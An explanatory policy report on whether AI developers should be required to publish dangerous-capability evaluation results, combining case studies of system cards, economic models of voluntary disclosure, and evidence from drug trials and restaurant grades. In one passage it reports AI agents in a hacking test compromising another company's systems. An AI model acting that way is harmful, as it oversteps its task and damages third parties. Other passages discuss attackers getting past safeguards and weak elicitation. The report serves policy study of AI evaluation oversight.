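# Public disclosure of dangerous-capability evaluations by AI developers, and the alternatives to requiring it

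## Dangerous-capability tests and the ways outsiders learn their results

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a well-protected computer system or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. It measures what the model is able to do, even if the model would normally refuse to do it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, run most of these tests themselves and largely decide what to publish about them. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on indirect disclosure, meaning what they can learn from voluntary reports, outside tests and released models. The alternative is required publication, a legal duty to publish the results or a summary of them.

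The term "dangerous-capability evaluation" goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), who came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They distinguished these evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test its propensity to do harm. They were concerned with damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deceiving people and spreading copies of itself to other computers. They also proposed a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues ends its makers did not intend. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic,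 since a model's refusals can fail and a thief can run a stolen copy without the company's filters.

### One test from threat to decision

Nobody can responsibly ask a model to help build a real weapon and see what happens, so testers work with stand-ins. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators identify a way the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that indicate whether it could do so, try to get the model to perform them, and take some action, such as withholding release, if it succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents a complete case. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.)

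OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on what it tests for and how it will respond, sets a threshold called "High" for biological and chemical threats. A model is High if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat of either kind, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. This definition is reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI hypothesizes that such people get stuck in the laboratory because they lack tacit knowledge and cannot work out why an experiment has failed.

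The proxy task is a set of 322 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and offers four to ten statements about it. The model earns credit only if it picks all the true statements and no false ones. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded that figure to 31% and used it to estimate how well the top fifth of experts do. Astra scored 55.78%.

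OpenAI did not rely on that score alone and ran three more tests of laboratory skill. Astra passed the indicative threshold on two, though on one of these only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. It fell short on the third, which required repairing errors in published protocols, scoring 41.36% against 54% for strong experts. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution, and noted that studies of people working in real laboratories might change its mind. Under the framework, a High rating means that the company must have strong safeguards in place before release: training the model to refuse, filters that scan conversations, and limits on who gets access. OpenAI also tested for the next threshold, "Critical", which in biology includes enabling an expert to develop a novel and highly dangerous threat. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests for Critical,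 so the High safeguards still applied.

This chain involves a good deal of judgment. The threshold is stated in words, and the 31% is OpenAI's attempt to attach a number to it. Beating virologists on a written test does not show that a novice using Astra could grow a virus. A low score would also be hard to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure on a proxy is reassuring only if the real task requires the skill the proxy measures, and only if the testers' elicitation (their prompts, tools and extra training) brought out the most the model could do. They think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, and want developers to publish the assumptions with their reasons.

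Companies also set their thresholds at different levels. In the twelve policies that METR compared, Anthropic's first weapons threshold concerned help to people with something like an undergraduate science degree, while Microsoft's "high" level also covered meaningful help to a PhD-level expert working on a novel weapon. Two companies that both rate a model "high" may therefore not mean the same thing. Three of the policies contained no capability thresholds.

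### Who needs the results, and what they need to know

Governments, other developers, security staff and the public use the same result for different purposes. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a government which learns of a new biological or cyber capability can have its national-security experts propose further tests or controls, and that another developer can revise its own safety framework before its next model shows the same ability. Security staff need to know how attractive a target they are guarding. When OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking, it encrypted stored copies of the model, tightened access to them and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI-policy publication Transformer, argues that society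 needs time to build its own defences, and that biosecurity experts cannot prepare for a capability they have not heard of.

Outsiders want to know what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and whether the company has judged both soundly. Evidence on one of these questions may reveal almost nothing about the others. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help towards a biological weapon. Anthropic uses automatic filters called classifiers to restrict biology work, and offers wider access through programmes for trusted users. Someone who asks the ordinary product a biology question and gets a refusal learns something about the filters but very little about what the model can do.

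For this reason, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) asks developers for results both with and without safeguards. It argues that results without safeguards matter even if attackers are very unlikely to get past them, because governments and researchers still need to prepare for the worst case. Astra's cyber results show how different the two kinds of results can be. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of prompts that try to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for its predecessor. A reader who saw only the refusal rates would know that the safeguards had improved, but not what the model could do without them.

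The soundness of a company's judgment is the hardest of the three for outsiders to assess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, needed approval only from its internal Safety Advisory Group, with no third-party validation. For Astra, OpenAI did give its biological scenarios to selected outsiders for feedback and validation, but it left the scenarios out of the system card because they might help an attacker. That precaution is reasonable, but it means ordinary readers know only that some check took place and cannot repeat it.

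### How results reach outsiders

Outsiders learn test results most directly from company reports. These include system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports, which are periodic documents in which a developer argues how large the risks from its models are, including models it has not released. Sometimes a company makes an announcement instead. In August 2026, almost four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the unfinished model.

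Outside evaluators (government institutes, nonprofits and firms that test models they did not build) provide a second opinion. SecureBio tested Astra before release and measured 57.8% on its virology test, close to OpenAI's own figure even though SecureBio treated refusals differently. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, while its predecessor solved 34. Both sets of results appear in OpenAI's system card, so the public still relies partly on the company to learn what outside evaluators found.

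Once a model is on the market, anyone can experiment with it within the limits of its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some failures of AI agents may appear only in real-world use, so tests before release would miss them. Outsiders also learn from incidents and leaks, though less systematically. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which revealed something about both the models' skill and the test's containment. Finally, the law can require a company to publish or report its results.

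Much of the debate depends on the difference between publishing information and reporting it to selected recipients. Kolt and colleagues mostly propose reporting. Governments would receive everything, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Test results, incidents and evidence of dangerous abilities would also go to independent experts and to other developers, provided those developers contributed information of their own. The general public would not be a recipient. One advantage of reporting is that a government can act on details that would be dangerous to publish. OpenAI's leadership used an internal report on safeguards when approving Astra's launch, and the system card contains only a summary of that report, without the information useful to attackers.

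Confidential reporting, however, is only as effective as the body that receives the reports. Kolt and colleagues want government bodies that can keep secrets and understand the material, and that have the legal authority to respond and will use it impartially. They concede that governments still have to build much of this capacity. If a government receives an alarming result and does nothing, the public has no way of knowing. Confidential reports therefore cannot replace public ones when the purpose is to hold the company or the government to account.

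### How voluntary reporting arose

The publication of these results depends on promises by developers. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to commitments with the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records their promise to publish a report for every significant new public release, including the safety evaluations conducted. The reports were to include results on dangerous capabilities to the extent that the companies judged disclosure responsible. The promise applied only to models more powerful than the frontier models of the time, GPT-4 and its rivals. A report in Fortune (2023) pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

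A company first piloted a safety framework in September 2023, and such frameworks became an international expectation at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories to the commitments made there, including Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not bring below them. Signatories also promised public transparency, but AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) allows them to withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share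 the fuller version with trusted actors such as their home governments.

Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. How well the companies have kept their promises is disputed. The White House text presented the promises as a stopgap until regulation covered the same ground. Several laws, including California's Senate Bill 53, now require part of what the companies had offered voluntarily.

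### Four tests of adequacy

This report uses four criteria to judge whether indirect disclosure is good enough: coverage (does the evidence include the riskiest model?), timing (does it arrive while people can still act on it?), accuracy (does it measure capability correctly?) and checkability (can an outsider verify it?). These criteria are the report's own and have no official standing.

The 2023 commitments were too narrow because their reporting promise concerned only public releases. A company could keep that promise and still publish nothing about a stronger model that it used only internally. OpenAI's early announcement about Astra went beyond the promise, but another developer in the same position could have stayed silent.

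Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests, according to Transformer. In the meantime, outsiders could not tell whether the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. Even a thorough report can come too late for people who wanted to object or prepare if it is published after release.

One of OpenAI's tests of Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to create a biological threat, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra answered 63.33% correctly, but it declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. This adjusted score is a deliberately cautious upper bound for the effect of refusals, so Astra's actual knowledge may be above or below the threshold. OpenAI published both scores. If it had published only the first, readers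 would have concluded that Astra was comfortably below the threshold, which the evidence does not support.

Outsiders can agree with a company's judgment and still be unable to check it. Anthropic judged, with some acknowledged uncertainty, that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the published evidence, reaches the same conclusion, but the reviewers had no way to confirm it. The review also objects that Anthropic relied on the subjective opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and disclosed no outside assessment of these particular risks. As a minimum remedy, it calls for an assessor who sees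 all the non-public data behind the decision, asks the company follow-up questions and publishes a conclusion.

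## When companies reveal bad news unprompted: economic theory and evidence from other industries

Most of what the public knows about dangerous capabilities comes from developers who chose to publish it. Since the early 1980s, economists have asked whether a company will reveal unflattering information about its own product if no law requires it. They first concluded that it would, because a sensible audience takes silence as bad news. Later work found several ordinary circumstances in which a company can profit from staying silent. None of the standard models concerns AI, so their relevance depends on which of their assumptions hold for AI developers. Drug trials and restaurant inspections offer some evidence on what companies do in practice.

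### The unravelling argument

Suppose five firms each sell one product, with qualities of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Buyers know these five qualities but not which firm has which. Each firm knows its own product's quality and can prove it for free, but cannot lie about it. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

If every firm stays silent, buyers expect the average and pay 50. The firms at 90 and 70 can earn more by proving their quality, so they do. Buyers now know that a silent firm is at 50, 30 or 10, and they pay only 30. At that price the firm at 50 prefers to publish. Buyers then pay the two remaining silent firms 20, so the firm at 30 publishes too. Only the firm at 10 is left, so buyers know its quality whether or not it publishes.

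Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that buyers can infer the end result immediately, without watching the process happen in stages. In one of his examples, a seller has a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller states only that the box holds at least six, a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

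Grossman proved the result for a single seller who has no competitors and will never deal with the buyer again, because he thought such a seller would be most tempted to mislead. He was thinking particularly of new products, since buyers know little about them and one firm may have no competitors for a while. In his model, a disclosure law adds nothing to a law against lying.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer must be able to verify the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Readers of a system card cannot verify this about a developer.

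A second version of Milgrom's model is closer to the position of AI developers. In this version, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman presents the best ones. If a developer ran forty tests and its readers could digest only five, it would show them the five most flattering. Milgrom's buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one shown, but never learns how much worse the omitted facts are. For safety tests, that may be the information readers need.

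### When disclosure costs something

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the argument. A firm then publishes only if its quality, minus the cost of publishing, exceeds what buyers pay a silent firm (Smith, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Stanford teaching slides). If publishing costs 15, the firms at 90, 70 and 50 still publish, but the two worst firms stay silent. The firm at 30 would keep only 15 if it published, while silence earns it 20, the average of the two worst firms.

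On average, buyers pay the right price for the two silent firms, but they overpay the worst firm by 10 and cannot tell which one it is. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, firms stay silent when their quality is below twice the cost of publishing. A cost of 10 silences the bottom fifth of firms, a cost of 25 silences the bottom half, and at a cost of 50 nobody publishes.

Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's findings that the cutoff for disclosure rises with the cost of disclosing and falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding a precise result does the firm more damage. The second finding suggests that the results of dangerous-capability tests are easier to withhold, since they are often hard to interpret for the reasons Barnett and Thiergart gave.

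According to Zhu, *Verrecchia (1983)* suggests that the competitive cost of disclosure may also shrink over time, lowering the cutoff, which could help explain why companies report some accounting figures late. An AI developer has a similar reason to wait, since a result that would help rivals in March may be common knowledge by September. But outsiders who needed to prepare in March gain little from a disclosure in September.

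For developers, the costs of disclosure include hiring someone credible to check the tests, telling competitors what is possible, and giving attackers useful details. Verrecchia's model assumes the same cost for every firm, and Smith records the common criticism that the cost should depend on what the firm has to reveal. That criticism is strong in the case of AI. A developer can safely publish the details of a test in which its model failed to help with a pathogen. If the model succeeded, a full account of how might be dangerous, so the results outsiders most need are also the riskiest to disclose.

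Smith's slides also describe a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which very good news provokes someone else to act against the firm, for instance by entering its market. In some outcomes, the firm discloses only middling results and withholds the very good and very bad ones. A developer that expects a startling score to attract regulators, thieves or imitators is in roughly the same position.

### When outsiders do not know whether a result exists

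Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a manager has any information. A manager without a result cannot prove that, so a manager with a bad result can pass for one who has none.

An example shows how much cover this provides. Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and each firm holds a test result with probability q. Firms with results above some cutoff T publish them, and those with results below T stay silent. The silent firms then include untested firms, which make up a share 1 − q of all firms and have an average quality of 50, and firms hiding a result, which make up a share q × T/100 of all firms and have an average quality of T/2.

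A firm exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so T has to equal the average quality of all the silent firms:

T = [50(1 − q) + (qT/100)(T/2)] / [(1 − q) + qT/100]

Multiplying out gives qT² + 200(1 − q)T = 10,000(1 − q). The positive solution is T = 100s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − q. The share of all firms that stay silent equals s.

| Chance that a firm holds a result (q) | Results below this stay hidden (T) | Silent firms, as a share of all firms | Firms hiding a result, as a share of silent firms |
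|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 10% | 90% |

When half the firms have a result, a firm that knows its quality is 5 can say nothing and buyers will value it at 41. When 90% have a result, buyers value silent firms much less, but nearly a quarter of the tested firms still hide what they found. The share of all firms hiding a result rises from 21% when half have one to 25% when three-quarters do, and is still about 22% when 90% do. More testing therefore does little to reduce concealment until almost every firm tests and the audience knows it.

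Outsiders will estimate q differently for different AI tests. If a developer's safety framework promises a biology test for every major model, q for that test is close to 1 and a missing result is informative. For a test that no framework mentions, q is much lower. Dye's buyers also know that the firm exists and has a product to sell. People who have never heard of an internal model cannot infer anything from a developer's silence about it.

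Smith mentions two variants with the same outcome, in which the manager who stays silent is informed but either doesn't care about the price or can't make the information credible. The second could easily apply to a developer whose tests are reassuring but whose readers can't check them. Such a developer gets little credit for publishing, and its silence lets companies with worse news stay silent without standing out.

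### When the audience is too trusting

All of the models so far assume an audience that thinks hard about what silence means. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in the laboratory. In each round, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

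If unravelling holds in this game, every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it, and receivers should guess 1 whenever a sender reveals nothing. If receivers instead treated silence as uninformative and guessed 3, senders with a 1 or a 2 would gain by staying silent.

The senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average they were right. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender withheld a number. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a later study of senders with several attributes to report, interprets the result as senders responding sensibly to receivers who partly ignored how a sender's information affects the choice to reveal it.

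Naivety can matter even when only part of the audience is naive. In the five-firm example, suppose half the buyers always value a silent firm at 50 and the other half reason correctly. If the two worst firms stay silent, the buyers who reason correctly value each at 20, so the average valuation is 35, which is more than either firm would get by publishing. A trusting minority among AI customers or journalists could have a similar, smaller effect.

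Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism about silence when players did not get repeated feedback. A laboratory player can learn within an hour what silence tends to mean. But the harms that dangerous-capability tests concern are rare, so a reader who trusts a quiet AI developer may go for years without learning whether that trust was sensible. On the other hand, the players were strangers playing for modest stakes, and a government institute with trained staff ought to do better, provided it knows which results to ask for.

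### Whether compulsory disclosure discourages testing

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, sellers already know the quality of what they sell. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) adds an earlier step, in which each firm decides whether to pay for a test. If a law makes firms publish whatever they learn, a bad result hurts them more, so they have less reason to test.

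The figures in this example are invented, but they are consistent with the straight-line demand curve in one of the paper's examples. A product is equally likely to be a safer or a more dangerous type. The firm earns 16 if buyers know it is the safer type, 4 if they know it is the more dangerous type, and 9 if everyone knows only the odds. Under a disclosure law, a firm that tests has an even chance of earning 16 or 4, for an average of 10. A firm that does not test earns 9, so the test is worth 1.

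Without the law, if half the firms have tested, those with good results publish them, and those with bad results stay silent, so buyers can't tell them from firms that never tested. Buyers lower their opinion of silent firms, which now earn about 7. A firm that tests has an even chance of earning 16 or 7, while a firm that doesn't test earns 7 for certain, so the test is worth more than 4. It is worth more than it was under the law because a firm can limit the damage from bad results by keeping them quiet, and because buyers' suspicion that silent firms are hiding something makes it worse to be untested.

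A firm whose test costs 3 will therefore run it only if the law lets it keep a bad result secret. If the law does, society learns some favourable results that it would otherwise have missed, but not the unfavourable ones. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either allowing secrecy or requiring disclosure can be better overall, but find no simple rule for when each is preferable. In their model, a disclosure law reduces testing but does not stop it, because the test still has some value to firms that must disclose the result.

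The result also holds only when firms are not liable for the harm their products cause, or are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, the two systems produce the same outcome, because buyers who expect full compensation do not care about the risk. The model also assumes that the government cannot tell firms what to test. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should require disclosure as well.

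In practice, governments only partly control how companies test their products. The American bicycle rule, for example, requires manufacturers to test brakes with a rider of 150 pounds but not with a heavier one. A law on AI might have the same limit, because it could list the tests a developer must run but would struggle to specify how hard the developer must try to bring out the model's abilities. A company worried about publishing a bad result could run every test on the list but put less effort into each.

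It is uncertain how strongly a publication rule would discourage frontier developers from testing. The rule is unlikely to end routine testing, because developers need to know what their models can do in order to sell them, and their safety frameworks already promise many of the tests. It is more likely to discourage optional work, such as an expensive study with people in a real laboratory or a search for a danger that nobody has yet asked about.

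Enforcement matters too. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state has some chance of discovering whether a firm holds a result, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath, powers a private auditor lacks.

### Third parties and impressive dangers

These economic models assume that buyers are the people who get hurt, so they pay less for a product they suspect. This assumption fails badly for AI. A business that buys a coding assistant is hardly affected by the chance that the same model might help a stranger build a biological weapon, because it shares that risk with everyone else and its own purchase barely changes it. The business might reason correctly that a silent developer has something to hide and still buy the product, but unravelling only happens if the audience penalizes developers for staying silent.

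Governments, investors who fear lawsuits, and staff who might leave could all be that audience. Smith points out that ordinary companies disclose bad news fairly often, more than the standard models can explain, and suggests that reputation and fear of litigation are reasons. Both could affect AI developers, but neither works as automatically as a falling price, and litigation is a weak threat when the harm has not yet happened.

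A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would care about strangers as well as customers, but the obstacle that weakens warranties also weakens liability. Grossman showed that a seller who cannot prove a product's quality can guarantee the outcome instead, as a lawyer does by charging more for a win than for a loss. This works when both sides can see the outcome and the seller can afford to pay. A developer cannot credibly offer to compensate the victims of a pandemic, and it might be impossible to show that its model contributed to one.

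The other difference is that "bad" news may be good for business. Suppose the five firms' quality scores measured hacking skill instead. The firm at 90 would have the most dangerous product, but also the one security companies most want to buy, so it would publish first. Its rivals would follow in order until only the last firm was silent, and customers would assume it was weak and hold that against it. By this reasoning, competition could push developers to publish alarming capability scores without any law. OpenAI's disclosure of Astra's perfect score at turning known software flaws into attacks fits this pattern, though the company may well have had other reasons.

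However, developers have more incentive to disclose some results than others. A model's skill at virology may impress drug companies, but a score on a weapons test attracts few customers and can oblige the developer to add safeguards and restrict access. Developers also have little reason to reveal that their filters are easy to defeat or that they ran a test carelessly. Voluntary reports are therefore likely to cover what models can do more fully than how well the safeguards work and how good the testing was.

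Publication may also affect the developers' rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a formal model of several teams racing to develop a very powerful AI, each able to gain speed by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger increases as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. The model leaves out the public and governments, which could use the same information to respond, so it cannot show whether publication is worthwhile. It does give a reason to consider who receives a result and how much the result reveals about a company's progress.

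### Drug trials and the regulator's full record

Outsiders usually struggle to measure how much companies conceal, because they can't see the withheld results. Drug trials in the United States are an exception. A company that wants to sell a new drug there must submit its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the unsuccessful ones, so researchers can later compare the agency's reviews with the results published in medical journals.

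*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's judgments of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals published about them. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals published only 3 of these with that conclusion and 11 in a form that suggested success, while 22 were not published at all. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's record. The drugs also appeared about a third more effective in the journals than in the full data.

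This resembles Dye's model, because doctors did not know how many trials had taken place and so had no reason to suspect that one was missing. It also goes beyond the model, because the 11 rewritten trials were published, but in a misleading form. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap arose because companies never submitted papers and how much because journals rejected them.

A 2022 update by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues covered 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published accurately, as were 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, only 11% of negative trials had been published accurately, counting questionable trials as negative. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect was roughly half what it had been for the older drugs. In the years between the two groups of drugs, leading journals had begun requiring researchers to register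 trials before starting them, and Congress had passed a law on reporting results. The improvement fits the idea that a public list of trials makes it harder to leave bad results unpublished, although 15 negative trials are a small sample and the study could not isolate the cause.

The law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. Drug companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. DeVito and colleagues thought weak enforcement was the likely explanation.

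Even so, the register let three outside researchers count each sponsor's missing results. In Dye's terms, the audience knew from the register that a trial had taken place. With a similar register for AI, developers would list their dangerous-capability tests before running them, so readers could see which results were never published.

Drug trials differ from AI tests in ways that weaken the comparison. A drug trial takes months or years and follows a written plan, whereas a developer can rerun an AI test in an afternoon with a different prompt. It is therefore much less clear what would count as one test on a register, or which of fifty runs is the result. The FDA also sees the evidence before a company may sell a drug, so there is a full record to compare with the published results. Researchers have no equivalent record for most AI tests. Finally, a failed antidepressant trial is clearly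 bad for sales and safe to publish, but a finding of dangerous capability does not always hurt sales and is not always safe to publish.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grades are a famous test of whether publishing information changes behaviour. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced window cards showing each restaurant's letter grade from its latest health inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. The study became a standard argument for disclosure laws because it suggested that the cards had prevented hospital admissions at little cost.

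*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the health finding with more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report, and the finding did not hold up. A very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so hospital admissions there were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. The same analysis showed the same apparent benefit in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. This removes the best-known evidence that the grades made people healthier, but it leaves open whether restaurants became cleaner or merely better at passing inspections.

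That distinction matters for AI, because a developer can also improve a published score without making its model safer. In other respects, restaurants are an easier case for disclosure. The diner who sees a C in the window is the person at risk and can eat elsewhere. A county inspector assigns the grade, whereas frontier developers mostly grade themselves. Foodborne illness is also common enough for researchers to count cases and discover, sixteen years later, that an encouraging result was wrong. Catastrophic misuse of AI has so far been too rare for anyone to check a disclosure rule this way.

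## Studies of what AI companies' safety reports contain

Dangerous-capability tests have no equivalent of the FDA's record of drug trials, so researchers study the companies' own reports. They check whether a company gives readers enough detail to interpret each result, and whether the results support its conclusion. Researchers can find gaps in the published reports this way, but not tests that a company ran and never mentioned.

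### Results with and without safeguards

For *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Dillon Bowen and three colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, read the reports that leading developers had published by early 2025 to see whether each had tested its model both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done both for o1 and gave detailed results. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but did not explain how often these still refused and published no such results for the versions with safeguards. Google had tested only the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5. It said the model refused more often than its predecessors, but gave no rates.

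Other reports contained much less. Meta publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in one sentence, reporting that it had detected no meaningful help to malicious actors. Readers could not tell which version Meta had tested. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model included no safety evaluation. Bowen and colleagues did not score the reports or draw a formal sample, so their survey is closer to a set of examples than a measurement of the industry.

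The researchers also ran an experiment to show why a single number is misleading. Developers keep the versions of their models without safeguards private, so the researchers estimated each model's chemistry knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice questions. The questions are relevant to weapons but sound harmless enough that models almost never refuse them. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied with them.

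Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 each complied with 10–15% of the dangerous requests, but Gemini answered 45% of the chemistry questions correctly and o1 answered 70–75%. An attacker who got past o1's safeguards would therefore have a more knowledgeable assistant. Readers who saw only the compliance rates would miss this difference. The chemistry scores alone would also mislead them, because GPT-4o scored about the same as o1 but complied with half the requests.

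The table sorts the four models into low and high capability using a 60% chemistry score as the dividing line, which Bowen and colleagues chose for illustration. The developers have since replaced all four models.

| Capability | Safeguards | Models in this group (chemistry score; compliance with dangerous requests) | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Strong | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (55%; 10–15%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (45%; 10–15%) | Release is probably safe, even if users can download the model |
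| Low | Weak | None | Release may be safe, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| High | Strong | o1 (70–75%; 10–15%) | Release through the company's own service may be safe, if attackers cannot steal the model or get round its safeguards |
| High | Weak | GPT-4o (70–75%; 50%) | The safeguards need strengthening before any release |

If the threshold moves to 80%, all four models count as low in capability, and GPT-4o goes from the worst group to one where release may be acceptable. A reader therefore needs the company's threshold as well as both results. The figures are also rough, because a model with a compliance rate of 10–15% complied with only four to six of the 39 requests, and the chemistry questions set a lower limit on what a model knows.

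One objection to this proposal is that a company needs only one good argument for safety. Refusals hardly matter if a model cannot help make a weapon, and a model's knowledge matters less if it reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply by citing the need to prepare for the worst case, and add that refusal rates for a harmless model show whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one. The worst-case argument is stronger, because attackers may find a way past the safeguards long after a company has published its refusal rates.

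Bowen and colleagues want companies to tell the public, at a minimum, which thresholds a model has crossed, and to give the full methods and results to government institutes in confidence.

### What readers need to interpret a test

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports with STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks). The reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro all came out in spring 2025, before the checklist existed.

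The checklist has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives for different kinds of test, so at most 23 apply to any one test. For most tests, two of the researchers separately judged whether the report met, partly met or did not meet each criterion. All three researchers then settled the disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test but 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. The companies often left out different things, and 16 of the 23 criteria had been at least partly met by some company on some test. Companies could therefore make much of the improvement Reed and colleagues want by copying one another.

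No report met the other seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, or a statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission is especially serious because outsiders who do not know which score would have counted as dangerous cannot tell whether the company based its conclusion on the results or interpreted them afterwards to fit it.

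Small choices of method can also hide a change in capability. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models in its harder format, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. There is no sign that OpenAI concealed anything, since it disclosed which format it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only later.

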